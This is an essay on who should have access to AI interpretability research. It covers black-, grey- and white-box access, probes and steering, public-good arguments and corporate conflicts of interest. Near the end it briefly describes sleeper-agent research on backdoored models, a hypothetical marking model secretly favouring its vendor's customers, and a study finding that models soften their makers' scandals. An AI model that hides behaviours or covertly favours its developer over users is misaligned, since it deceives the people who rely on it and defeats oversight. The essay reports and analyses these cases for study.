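# Who Should Have Access to Interpretability Research and Its Findings

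## What there is to have access to

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Current models learn from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down, so even their developers have to study them after training to understand how they work. For a long time, outsiders had much the same access to models as developers did. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that most academic work on evaluating AI has used models with open parameters, data and methods. Many of the most capable models are now closed, which means the developer keeps the model on its own servers and other people can reach it only through a product or a programming interface (an API).

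People disagree about who should be able to study such models from the inside and who should learn the findings. Some people hold that knowledge of how widely used systems work should be common property, and that secrecy gives power to the few companies that control them. Others worry that the same knowledge would help people copy or misuse the models. The word "access" covers enough different things that two people can both call for more of it and want unrelated policies.

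### A yes-or-no question, from the inside

Suppose an examination board uses a language model to mark a Spanish vocabulary test. A candidate correctly writes that "carne" means "meat". The software asks the model whether "carne" means "meat" and tells it to answer Yes or No. The model answers No, and the candidate loses the mark.

To get that answer, the software first splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the question. The intermediate numbers each layer produces are called activations, and these change with every input. Together the weights and activations make up the model's internals.

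The last layer produces logits, one raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If Yes scores 2, No scores 3, and everything else scores too low to matter, No gets e³/(e² + e³), or about 0.73, and Yes gets about 0.27. Log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.31 for No and −1.31 for Yes. A sampling algorithm then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, depending on the settings.

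The candidate sees only the word "No" from the marking system, while someone with the log-probabilities sees that the model was leaning 73 to 27. An outsider without them could estimate that split by repeating the question with random sampling switched on and counting the answers, but a hundred tries would leave a standard error of more than four percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about two thousand. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for log-probabilities on this practical ground, since they let an evaluator read the distribution directly instead of estimating it from samples.

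None of this explains why the model leaned towards No. To investigate that, a researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the activations. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model, saves the activations at the last token, and fits a classifier to separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients define a direction in the space of activations, with "true" towards one end and "false" towards the other. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) applied this method to question-and-answer pairs, with a separate probe for every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Probes on many heads did no better than chance. On other heads the probes worked, and a second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the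 first, still beat chance, so whatever the probes were picking up did not lie along a single line.

Such a probe, applied to the candidate's question, might output "true" at a middle layer even though the model then printed "No". That would suggest that the model had the right information and lost it before the output, or it might mean that the probe was detecting something else. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence, as one would expect if the probes had learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

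Researchers can find out by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and seeing how its answer changes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes an experiment very close to the running example, with a prompt that even includes the sentence about "carne". The model had to label statements TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters took a probe's direction and scaled it so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe reading as the average true one. They then added it to the activations of false statements and measured the shift in the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. On their scale, 0 means that the addition had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

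Steering a model in any direction might disturb it, so experiments need control directions for comparison. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction learned from 200 questions had a statistically significant effect on the correctness of answers to 617 others, while steering along a random direction or a perpendicular one did not. Correctness was measured by keyword overlap, which is crude. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering flipped the label in almost all cases for every model tested except Qwen. Those results come from the layer and strength that flipped the most labels, so they show the best case for steering.

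The direction that reads a concept best is apparently not the one that changes it best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This matters for access because a company can allow reading without allowing changes. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, treat reading and changing as separate permissions and note that each can exist without the other. For example, a researcher can learn something by setting part of a model to zero without seeing the values that were there before.

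### Four different things to hold

The example contains four things a person might want access to: the model's internals, the tools for reading them, the findings (claims about how the model works, such as what a given direction represents), and an explanation of one decision for the person it affects. People often have access to some of these without the others.

If the examination board runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, it has access to the internals and could record every activation behind every mark. But if nobody on its staff has ever trained a probe, it has hundreds of billions of numbers and no idea what any of them do. Running the model also takes money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can actually use. According to its figures, running Llama 3.1 405B,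 an open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end processors at about $25,000 each, even for a reduced-precision version and before the cost of servers. A student who has downloaded the file but has only a laptop technically has access to the internals but can't use it.

She may well have the tools, though. A linear probe is ordinary logistic regression, and any statistics package will fit one. But if the board uses a closed model, she has no activations to fit one to. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can still train a probe on activations she never sees, provided the developer runs the computation for her.

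Findings are the easiest thing to share. A reader can learn that the best probe is not the best steering direction without having a model or any software, but cannot check it without them. The reader also cannot always apply the finding to another system, because a direction is a list of numbers that only has meaning inside one model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports, however, that a probe moved between models by a linear map kept 81 to 91 per cent of its above-chance performance (steering effects mostly survived less well), but fitting that map requires activations from both models.

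The candidate, by contrast, wants to know why she lost the mark, and a letter admitting that the system failed to recognise a correct translation would be enough. Casper and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions, including the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, and that the explanation may entitle them to a remedy. She does not need weights, a probe or an interest in the literature. A researcher with all three might still be unable to help her, because finding a direction that tracks truth across thousands of statements does not settle what went wrong with this one.

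Different people may hold the four, but producing them is interdependent work. Someone needs internals and tools to produce a finding. An explanation is only worth having if it is accurate, which the US standards institute NIST, in a report that Casper and colleagues cite, defines as correctly reflecting the reason for the output. Casper and colleagues consider explanations built from inputs and outputs alone often unreliable. So whoever writes the candidate's letter probably needs access to the internals, even though she doesn't.

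### Levels of access

The usual terms for the first of the four, the internals, come from software testing. The table below follows Casper and colleagues, who added "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access.

| Level | What the holder gets in the "carne" case | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The answer "No", and further answers to further questions | Test sets, hand-written attacks, other tests of behaviour |
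| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the log-probabilities of Yes and No | All of the above, plus more exact estimates of behaviour and attacks that use the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, but no copy of the weights | All of the above, plus probes, steering, fine-tuning (further training) and attacks that use the model's gradients |
| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients themselves | The same research, with the ability to copy the model |
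| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, results of the company's own tests | Tracing behaviour to data or training choices, checking the developer's methods, designing better tests |

Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Of the techniques that Casper and colleagues list, only copying the parameters requires full rather than de facto white-box access. If that is right, outsiders can study a model's internals without possessing them, so an argument against handing over the weights is not by itself an argument against letting outsiders run probes.

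Outside-the-box material is a separate category because the weights alone do not show how a model was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, and learned after publication that the model had never undergone it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, claim more generally that code and weights without documentation and training data do not give people the freedom to study a system. That is why people distinguish an open-weight model from a fully open one, whose developer also releases the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints (saved versions from during training). Full white-box access to the marking model might show that it represents "carne" badly, but it would be far easier to tell from the training records whether the cause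 was too little Spanish in training or a later round of fine-tuning.

Access can cover more than a model and its documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also lists board minutes, computing logs, staff interviews and user complaints among the sources that an auditor of a leading AI company might ask for.

Bucknall and Trager (2023) divide access more finely than the boxes do, into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and "meta" access to such things as training data, snapshots from training and families of related models. They reviewed 66 AI safety papers to see which kinds of access the research had used. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, a count surely inflated because the sample started from the publications of five AI organisations.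 Another 9 studied open models, and 2 mixed several routes. None relied on an API alone, and sampling does not explain this, since in August 2023 none of the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users inspect or modify internals. One interpretability researcher told Bucknall and Trager that for this kind of work "you'd need everything". Evaluation papers, which mostly test behaviour, often used APIs.

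Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues classify chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, but Casper and colleagues reserve it for de facto white-box access and above. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically leaves it out. A company that announces "grey-box access" therefore commits to very little unless it lists what that access includes.

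Charnock and colleagues try to fix this with three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which combines access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They propose the levels as interpretations of "appropriate" in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access but doesn't define the term.

AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 business days. The evaluator can query versions of the model that lack the usual safety training, read the model's chain-of-thought, and switch off the input and output filters. AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data, the company's full internal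 reports, and more than 20 days.

Interpretability research requires AL3 access. Charnock and colleagues mention a view of inner activations as a possible form of grey-box access, but they do not list it under AL2. An evaluator at AL2 could find that the marking model leaned 73 to 27 towards No, and could fine-tune it to see whether it gets better at Spanish, but she could not train a probe on its activations. Charnock and colleagues think companies can provide AL2 today and describe AL3 as experimental, so under this scheme a company could meet the current state of the art without letting any outsider see a model's activations.

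### Who holds what in late 2026

Staff at the companies that build closed models have the most access. Those with permission can read and change a model's internals, look up its training data, use in-house tools and see the company's unpublished findings.

A few selected outsiders have the next most access, though considerably less. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with chain-of-thought, and that none had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. As partial exceptions, OpenAI and Anthropic had given government testing bodies in the UK and US several versions of their safety filters to attack, along with details of how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues used public information, so private arrangements could have gone further. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a company,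 might see much more, depending on which of its internal systems they can use.

Researchers with open-weight models can do everything in the white-box row on those models without anyone's permission, and they can publish what they find. But they need the hardware, they often lack the training data, and most of the argument is about closed models, whose weights they can't access.

The general public can use the products and read whatever companies and researchers choose to publish. In principle, anyone with the equipment can also run models whose weights are open. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments of AI systems in early 2026 relied on public information and publicly accessible products, so many professional assessors had the same material as the public.

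## The argument that knowledge of AI systems is a public good

The main argument for publishing findings about how AI models work comes from economics, where knowledge is a textbook example of a public good. People who want AI research shared or publicly funded often use the term. Its economic meaning is narrower than "something that is good for the public".

### What kind of good a finding is

Economists define a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if keeping people from using it is impossible or too expensive to be worthwhile. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure and gives street lighting as one example. One pedestrian's use of a street lamp leaves just as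 much light for the next, and there is no practical way to switch the lamp off only for people who haven't paid.

Combining the two tests gives four kinds of good, although both properties are matters of degree.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an hour on a processor | Common-pool resource: the server capacity of an open website |
| Non-rival | Club good: a finding that a company keeps on its internal network | Public good: a finding in a freely available paper |

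A finding is always non-rival, because a thousand people can know that a model represents "carne" badly without using the fact up. Whether it is excludable depends on what its owner does with it. While a company keeps the finding internal, it is a club good, like a streaming service's catalogue, and publishing it makes it a public good. Much knowledge of AI systems is a club good today, so calling it a public good isn't quite true as a description. The argument is that it should be one. Joseph Stiglitz made a similar allowance in his 1999 essay on knowledge as a global public good. He considered knowledge an impure public good because a published mathematical theorem is non-rival and non-excludable, but the owner of a trade secret can withhold it.

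The idea of a public good overlaps with that of a commons, a resource that a group shares and has to look after. Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom applied the idea of a commons to knowledge in a 2007 book, which distinguished ideas from the artefacts that carry them and the facilities that store those artefacts. A library can lose its funding even though the ideas in its books can't run out. Calling something a commons therefore raises the question of who maintains it and sets the rules.

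Software is open source if its licence lets anyone run, study, modify and redistribute it. "Digital public good" is a label that the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, awards to software, data, content and AI systems that meet nine requirements, including an open licence, relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and precautions against harm. Economists would call a published theorem a public good even if it had no bearing on those goals, but it would not qualify for the label.

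### The argument in steps

1. People can reuse a finding about how a model works any number of times without loss.
2. Secrecy stops other people from checking findings and building on them.
3. Companies do too little research whose benefits go mainly to others.
4. So researchers and companies should share findings, and public money should pay for some of the research.

Reuse and checking are reasons to share existing findings, and underinvestment is a reason to fund new research. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other.

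The two halves also conflict, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. Once information exists, it is most efficient to let everyone have it for the cost of transmitting it, but then nobody can earn anything by producing it. If the producer charges more, too few people will use it. Arrow proposed that the government, or some other body that doesn't need to make a profit, finance research, which is why sharing and public funding usually appear together.

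### Reusing a finding

Anyone who shares a finding still has it. A company that publishes one may lose its lead over a rival, though, which can make it less willing to invest.

The case for sharing is stronger for methods, including reports that a method failed, than for measurements of one model. A direction in a model's activations has meaning only inside that model, and companies replace their models often, so an exact measurement may be useful to few people and only for a short time. A method for finding such directions can still be useful after every model it was tried on has been replaced.

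A common objection is that using a finding takes hardware and expertise, so giving it away helps only people who have both. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models, calling open weights "inert" without the computing power and engineering to run them. Its analogy is a library of free, openly licensed books whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but access to their contents works like a club, open only to people who can pay for a guide.

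This is right about models and only partly right about findings. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a submission to the US government, describe how researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, and taught them to chess grandmasters. A grandmaster who has learned a concept can use it at the board without running AlphaZero at all. (They add that one of the players went on to become world champion, but give no evidence that the lessons were the reason.)

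Publishing findings can also save processor time. In a hypothetical case, finding the layer of a large model where a truth probe works best takes 500 hours of processor time, and running the probe there takes one. Twenty research groups that each search for the layer will use 10,000 hours. If the first group publishes the answer and the other nineteen confirm it, the total is 519. Any result that takes much more processor time to find than to confirm will produce a similar saving, and the groups with the least hardware might not have been able to do the search at all.

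Sharing may still help the rich more than the poor. The Digital Public Goods Alliance warns of a "paradox of openness" that can favour well-resourced actors over disadvantaged communities. The warning concerns AI companies whose crawlers copy open websites and leave volunteers with larger server bills. But findings, unlike server capacity, are non-rival, so a large company that uses a published finding takes nothing from a student who wants to use it too. The student would benefit more with processors and training, which is a reason to fund both.

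### Checking a finding

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that sharing is one of the norms of science. Scientists build their findings on other people's work, so the findings belong to the community, and keeping them secret breaks the norm. Another of his norms was organised scepticism, which means that the community should examine a claim before accepting it. This is difficult for researchers who don't have access to the evidence.

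Secrecy doesn't necessarily stop research, though. In a March 2025 submission, Bau and colleagues reported that interpretability work on reasoning models, which produce a long internal monologue before they answer, had concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights. OpenAI had deployed reasoning models earlier, and they rated those models as better, but OpenAI gave researchers no access to the internal computation. Secrecy therefore kept researchers from learning about OpenAI's models in particular, and how much they missed depends on whether R1 works the same way inside.

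Their further claim that only Chinese reasoning models met the technical prerequisites for this research applies to early 2025. The dependence on foreign models seems to have lasted longer. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from Ai2, the US non-profit behind the fully open Olmo models, still describes American researchers as relying more and more on capable open models from abroad.

As a compromise, a company might publish its findings but keep the model closed. Suppose the company behind the exam board's marking model does this, and publishes an honest and entirely accurate account of the model's features, the patterns in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. According to the account, one feature represents "correct translation" but responds weakly to Spanish words for food, and strengthening it fixes most of the wrong marks.

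An outsider can test part of the account. If it is right, the model should do worse on "carne" and "queso" than on "mesa" and "silla", and she could check this by asking the product a few hundred questions. But other faults inside the model could produce the same mistakes, so a positive result wouldn't show that the feature was responsible. She could also try the company's method on an open model, which might show that the method can work, but not that it worked here. She may also be testing the wrong system. Tan and colleagues note that researchers often cannot verify which version of a model they have been given, or whether it matches the one in production.

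Suppose someone has only a company's word for its account of a model, and starts out 70 per cent confident in accounts of this kind. If the company would have published the same account whether or not it was correct, its publication is no evidence either way, and their confidence should stay at 70 per cent. Suppose an independent team then gets access to the model and tries to reproduce the result, using a test that 90 per cent of correct accounts and 10 per cent of incorrect ones pass. If this account passes, the probability that it is correct rises to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 95 per cent.

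A true finding can be fully public and still be of limited use, because readers can't tell it from a false one. An exam board that relied on such a finding would in practice be relying on the company. If checking is part of the reason for sharing findings, someone independent has to be able to test them. The company doesn't have to publish the weights for this to happen. One outside team could run the test for everyone who trusts it, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, runs outsiders' code on a model without giving them its parameters.

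Independent access also produces findings that a developer has little reason to look for. A company that sells a model on its benchmark scores, for example, is unlikely to volunteer evidence that those scores overstate the model's improvement. Ai2 cites a study of Olmo 3 in which outside researchers, using its training data and checkpoints, found that reworded versions of benchmark questions can make a model seem to have improved more than it has.

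### Weights that nobody can read

When anyone can download a model's weights but nobody understands the model, the file is close to a public good by both tests, since it is easy to copy and its developer can't recall the copies. But there is no finding to reuse, so in Hess and Ostrom's terms the public has the artefact but not the idea. Similarly, anyone can look at photographs of inscriptions in Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, but nobody can read them.

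Anyone who has a model's weights can train probes on it and try steering it, as well as observe its outputs. Tan and colleagues contrast open-weight models with open-source software, where the code lets people see how a program works, reproduce it and verify claims about it. They call weights "only the finished artifact" and write that researchers without the training data and methods "can only observe outputs", which understates what open weights allow. But if probes and steering didn't work, Tan and colleagues would be right, and publishing the weights would give people a working tool without any knowledge of how it works.

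There would still be some reason to publish them, because anyone who invented a better method could apply it without asking permission. Bau and colleagues are sure that such methods will come. With the right tools, they write, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". They point to the chess concepts and the tens of thousands of features researchers have extracted from Evo 2, a biology model. These results are good evidence that the methods find things, but very weak evidence that they could find everything. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, is less confident. It acknowledges scepticism about the field and reports company projections that a reliable understanding of models' internals could take five to ten years.

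When a model's weights are public but nobody can interpret them, the developer has nothing left to disclose, so the public-good argument supports funding tools and researchers. Companies have little incentive to do this work, because rivals could apply anything a company published to the same weights.

### Who pays for the research

Suppose a project to understand a common type of model error costs $10 million. It would save the company that ran it $6 million, and save other companies and their customers $20 million. The company won't run it, although the total benefit exceeds the cost by $16 million. The company might make up its $4 million loss by selling the result, but Arrow noticed that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

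In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists asks the US government to make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The plan's priorities are meant for work that industry is unlikely to do because the commercial returns may not be immediate.

It is unclear how much research is missing. The memo cites interpretability research by leading AI companies, and one of Bau's co-authors, Tom McGrath, co-founded Goodfire, a start-up whose whole business is interpretability. A company that understands its own model can fix it faster and reassure its customers, and it keeps those benefits for itself. The shortage is probably in work that no particular company profits from, such as reproducing someone else's result, studying a competitor's model, or finding out why one candidate lost one mark. The memo does not estimate this shortage, and it concedes that the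 government may first need to know more about which companies do enough.

Companies can reply that keeping their findings secret lets them recover the cost of research. If they had to publish everything they learned, rivals would benefit without paying, and companies would do less research. Patents address this by offering a temporary monopoly in return for disclosure, but a company can't patent the fact that a model represents food words badly.

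The objection is strong for findings that make a model cheaper to train or better at its job. It is weaker for research that a company must do anyway to get its product working, and it has almost no force for research that taxpayers have already funded. Companies also publish a fair amount of interpretability research by choice, so they presumably expect some return that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as a better reputation or better recruits. And when a company publicly cites a finding as a reason to trust its model, it is reasonable to ask for the evidence. On balance, the objection defeats a general duty to publish but leaves a narrower one, which covers publicly funded findings and those that companies use to reassure people.

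The two main proposals for public money differ in what the public would get. Bau and colleagues ask the US government for sustained funding for interpretability research, including NDIF, and for a working group on interpretability and control standards within NIST. They also want the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense to build computing resources and allocate them to interpretability researchers, which would partly answer the objection about hardware. Bau runs NDIF, so part of the request is for his own project. This isn't evidence against the project, but a funder should seek an independent opinion of it.

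Their submission is mostly about American dominance, which fits awkwardly with public-good reasoning. Dominance is rival, because one country can lead only if others are behind. A published finding helps a laboratory in Beijing as much as one in Boston, so a government that cared only about its lead might prefer to fund the research and classify the results.

Bau and colleagues answer with an analogy to AOL, which once dominated internet access in the United States. AOL relied on controlling that access and lost out to companies such as Google that made the open web usable. Bau and colleagues expect closed AI companies to repeat AOL's mistake. One example is weak evidence, and AOL had other troubles, including the arrival of broadband. The example also doesn't support sharing findings, because Google grew rich by making sense of the open web with ranking methods that it kept largely to itself.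 At most, it favours open systems with private companies competing to explain them.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a longer route from making interpretability a priority to funding it. Once interpretability is in the plan, the White House budget office could tell agencies to align their budgets with it. Agencies such as DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation would then include it in their budget requests, and Congress would decide what to appropriate. The money could be distributed as grants, prizes, tax credits or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. The Federation also recommends research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix national-security weaknesses. It recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they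 buy AI for high-stakes uses, and count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability to do this, which the Federation acknowledges is difficult at present.

Some of these instruments would produce public knowledge and others might not. A grant can require researchers to publish their results. But a tax credit lowers the cost of research that a company may then keep secret, an advance market commitment buys a product, and joint work on security weaknesses will often stay confidential, perhaps rightly. The memo doesn't make publication a condition of any of them, so it argues for public spending but not for making the findings public. A government that accepted the whole argument would have to add that condition on its own.

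Governments can also spread public money too thinly. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund computing power and the running of open models, as well as their training. They describe European projects that trained models for particular languages, mostly with public resources. The projects met their own goals, but they split the available computing power into shares too small to train a frontier model. Interpretability costs less than training, but work on the largest models could run into the same problem.

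### AI systems as digital public goods

UN bodies have used the language of public goods for whole AI systems. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted in 2024, includes a commitment to develop open AI models "that benefit society as a whole". The Digital Public Goods Alliance began accepting AI systems for certification in May 2025. Stinckwich and colleagues assessed the results in a June 2026 report for the Asian Development Bank.

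In early July, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among its 243 entries. That fits the report's executive summary, which says that "very few" meet the standard. However, people have cited the report for the stronger claim that no AI system has ever qualified, because the foreword by Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, says that "not a single AI system" has formal recognition. That claim was wrong within weeks of publication, if not before.

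*AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) sets out rules that require a developer to release, under open licences, the system's code, architecture and weights, and all the data used to train, validate and test it. A model trained on confidential hospital records could not qualify as a digital public good, however useful it was, unless the hospital published the records.

Stinckwich and colleagues prefer to describe degrees of openness and allow controlled access to sensitive data. *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, by alliance staff Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), instead defends openness as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. It accepts that this excludes some useful systems for now, and calls for better ways of governing data before anyone considers relaxing the rule. The strict rule clearly helps with checking findings, because it lets outsiders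 trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Neither approach would add much to knowledge of the leading closed models, whose developers have shown no sign of releasing the weights, let alone the data.

The certificate also covers what a developer has released, and is little evidence of whether anyone understands it. Applicants have to document a model's performance, limitations and possible biases, and provide some information on how it reaches decisions, but they don't have to explain its internal computation. An AI system could therefore meet all nine requirements and still be as difficult to interpret as the model in the hard case above. A reproducible finding about a closed model could also be a public good even though the model itself could not be certified.

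The people consulted for the report wanted more than openness. Those in countries less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, systems that work in local languages and training, although the survey had only 37 participants. In October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance launched a collection of digital public goods for AI development, a more modest next step than certifying large models. The first entries included language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models.

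## How opacity gives power to those who control the models

Secrecy about AI models wastes knowledge even when the company means well. A separate complaint is that secrecy gives the company power over people who can't inspect its models, including its customers, critics and regulators.

How much of this power wider access could remove depends on why outsiders can't see how the models work. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. Companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret, many people lack the technical training to understand how such systems work, and machine-learning algorithms are hard for anyone to follow at the scale where they become useful.

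The candidate who lost a mark over "carne" might face all of these at once: the vendor keeps the model closed, nobody at the exam board has ever trained a probe, and even an expert with full access might be unable to explain the error.

Wider access removes the secrecy around models but not their complexity, although more researchers might make faster progress in understanding them. People without training still couldn't read a model's activations, but not everyone needs to. Most people can't read a company's accounts either, and they rely on accountants, who can help only if they get to see the books.

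A company can control a model without understanding it, so the model's complexity can give the company an advantage over outsiders even though it confuses both. The company can train the model to behave differently without knowing which internal patterns changed, much as people trained dogs long before there was any neuroscience. Outsiders have to work out what the training did, usually without having seen the training.

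### Companies as interpreters of their own models

Anthropic's post about "emotion concepts" in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a "Try Claude" button at the top. The research behind the post identified patterns inside the model associated with emotions such as fear and desperation, and argued that they affect what the model does. Haley Moller's essay *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* (2026) uses the page to illustrate a conflict of interest. The people with the deepest access to a model are often those with the most to gain from showing that it can be understood and trusted.

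Moller accepts that the science may be sound and doesn't accuse anyone of fabrication. She thinks bias enters first through the choice of what to study, and then through emphasis and tone. She argues that almost every major result comes with two claims. The first is the empirical claim that researchers have found a certain mechanism in the model. The second is that the model is therefore governable, and that the people who found the mechanism are the ones to trust about it. Evidence for the first claim gives very little support to the second. Finding a pattern for desperation doesn't show that a company can find every dangerous pattern, or that it would delay a product if it found one.

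She reads Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents" in the same way. It showed that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training. If the worst dangers can't be seen from outside, people who can look inside become indispensable. Later research offered probes to detect the hidden behaviour.

On this reading, every result serves the company, because reassuring results make it look competent and alarming ones make it look necessary. The reading therefore doesn't help anyone decide which results to doubt. The sleeper-agent result was also awkward for its publisher, because it exposed a weakness in training methods that AI companies rely on.

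The complaint is more persuasive when it concerns results that readers never see. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) states that companies publish more selectively than universities, often have financial conflicts of interest, and may provide limited transparency. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire helped write the review, so this isn't just resentment from people without access, though the review notes that its views are not necessarily those of each author.

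Suppose a company tries a new method on 20 kinds of model misbehaviour, and it works on six. The company publishes six papers, all of them accurate. A reader who has seen only these papers will probably think the method usually works, though it failed on the other 14. Nobody outside the company can correct this impression, because nobody outside knows about the failures.

Interested parties have also exaggerated what the field has achieved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing against regulation, told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and the real progress modest. The firm was defending open-source models, so companies with closed models aren't the only ones with a motive to overstate how well people understand AI models.

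Company research also reaches a larger audience. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from companies and universities, and found that companies generally published fewer papers but received far more citations for each. Measured by total citations, their lead was even larger in research on safety and reliability. Citations measure attention, and company papers may get more of it because they are better. The line between the two groups is also blurred, since researchers constantly move between them. But if companies all overlook a problem, much of the field is likely to overlook it too.

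The obvious defence of the companies is that they know their own models best. Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with significantly advancing interpretability, and if companies stopped publishing, everyone else would know less. Moller doesn't want them to stop, but she wants readers to ask what each result demonstrates, what access made it possible, and whether it increases accountability or only confidence. That is good advice, but most readers can't follow it without independent checks, so the criticism supports those checks more than distrust of the companies' papers.

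The people who check models will have interests of their own. Moller points out that firms like Goodfire, which sell ways to interpret models, need customers to believe that models can be interpreted. Moller has an interest too, since her essay ends by asking readers to subscribe to her publication about who gets to explain AI. It's better to have several checkers with different interests than to look for a neutral one.

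Even an accurate explanation can persuade people of more than it should. Suppose the vendor traces the "carne" error to its cause and sends the exam board a clear report with diagrams. The board will probably trust the model more afterwards, though the report wouldn't settle whether a language model should mark exams. Moller, drawing on the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, observes that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't establish whether it should have made that decision, or whether people should have been using the system at all.

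### Loyalties that users cannot see

A company could also make its model serve the company's interests at users' expense. Suppose the vendor of the marking model also sells Spanish courses, and trains the model to give its own students the benefit of the doubt. Each mark would look defensible on its own, so to notice the pattern, the board would have to compare thousands of marks and know which candidates had taken the courses.

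There is evidence of something milder in real products. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' scandals. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 of those companies' models about them, and scored how favourable each response was. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a pattern afterwards.

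Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. If the models were impartial, differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The estimated bias for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to all the others. This is larger than it looks, because no usable model could score near 1.

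The individual answers are unremarkable. One test gave Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and asked how the user should change their behaviour towards the company. The model recommended no significant change, because the delay concerned service quality rather than trust. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to Anthropic, yet it reads like sensible advice. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and Anthropic writes in its own that it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests. Ordinary users can't tell whether the models comply.

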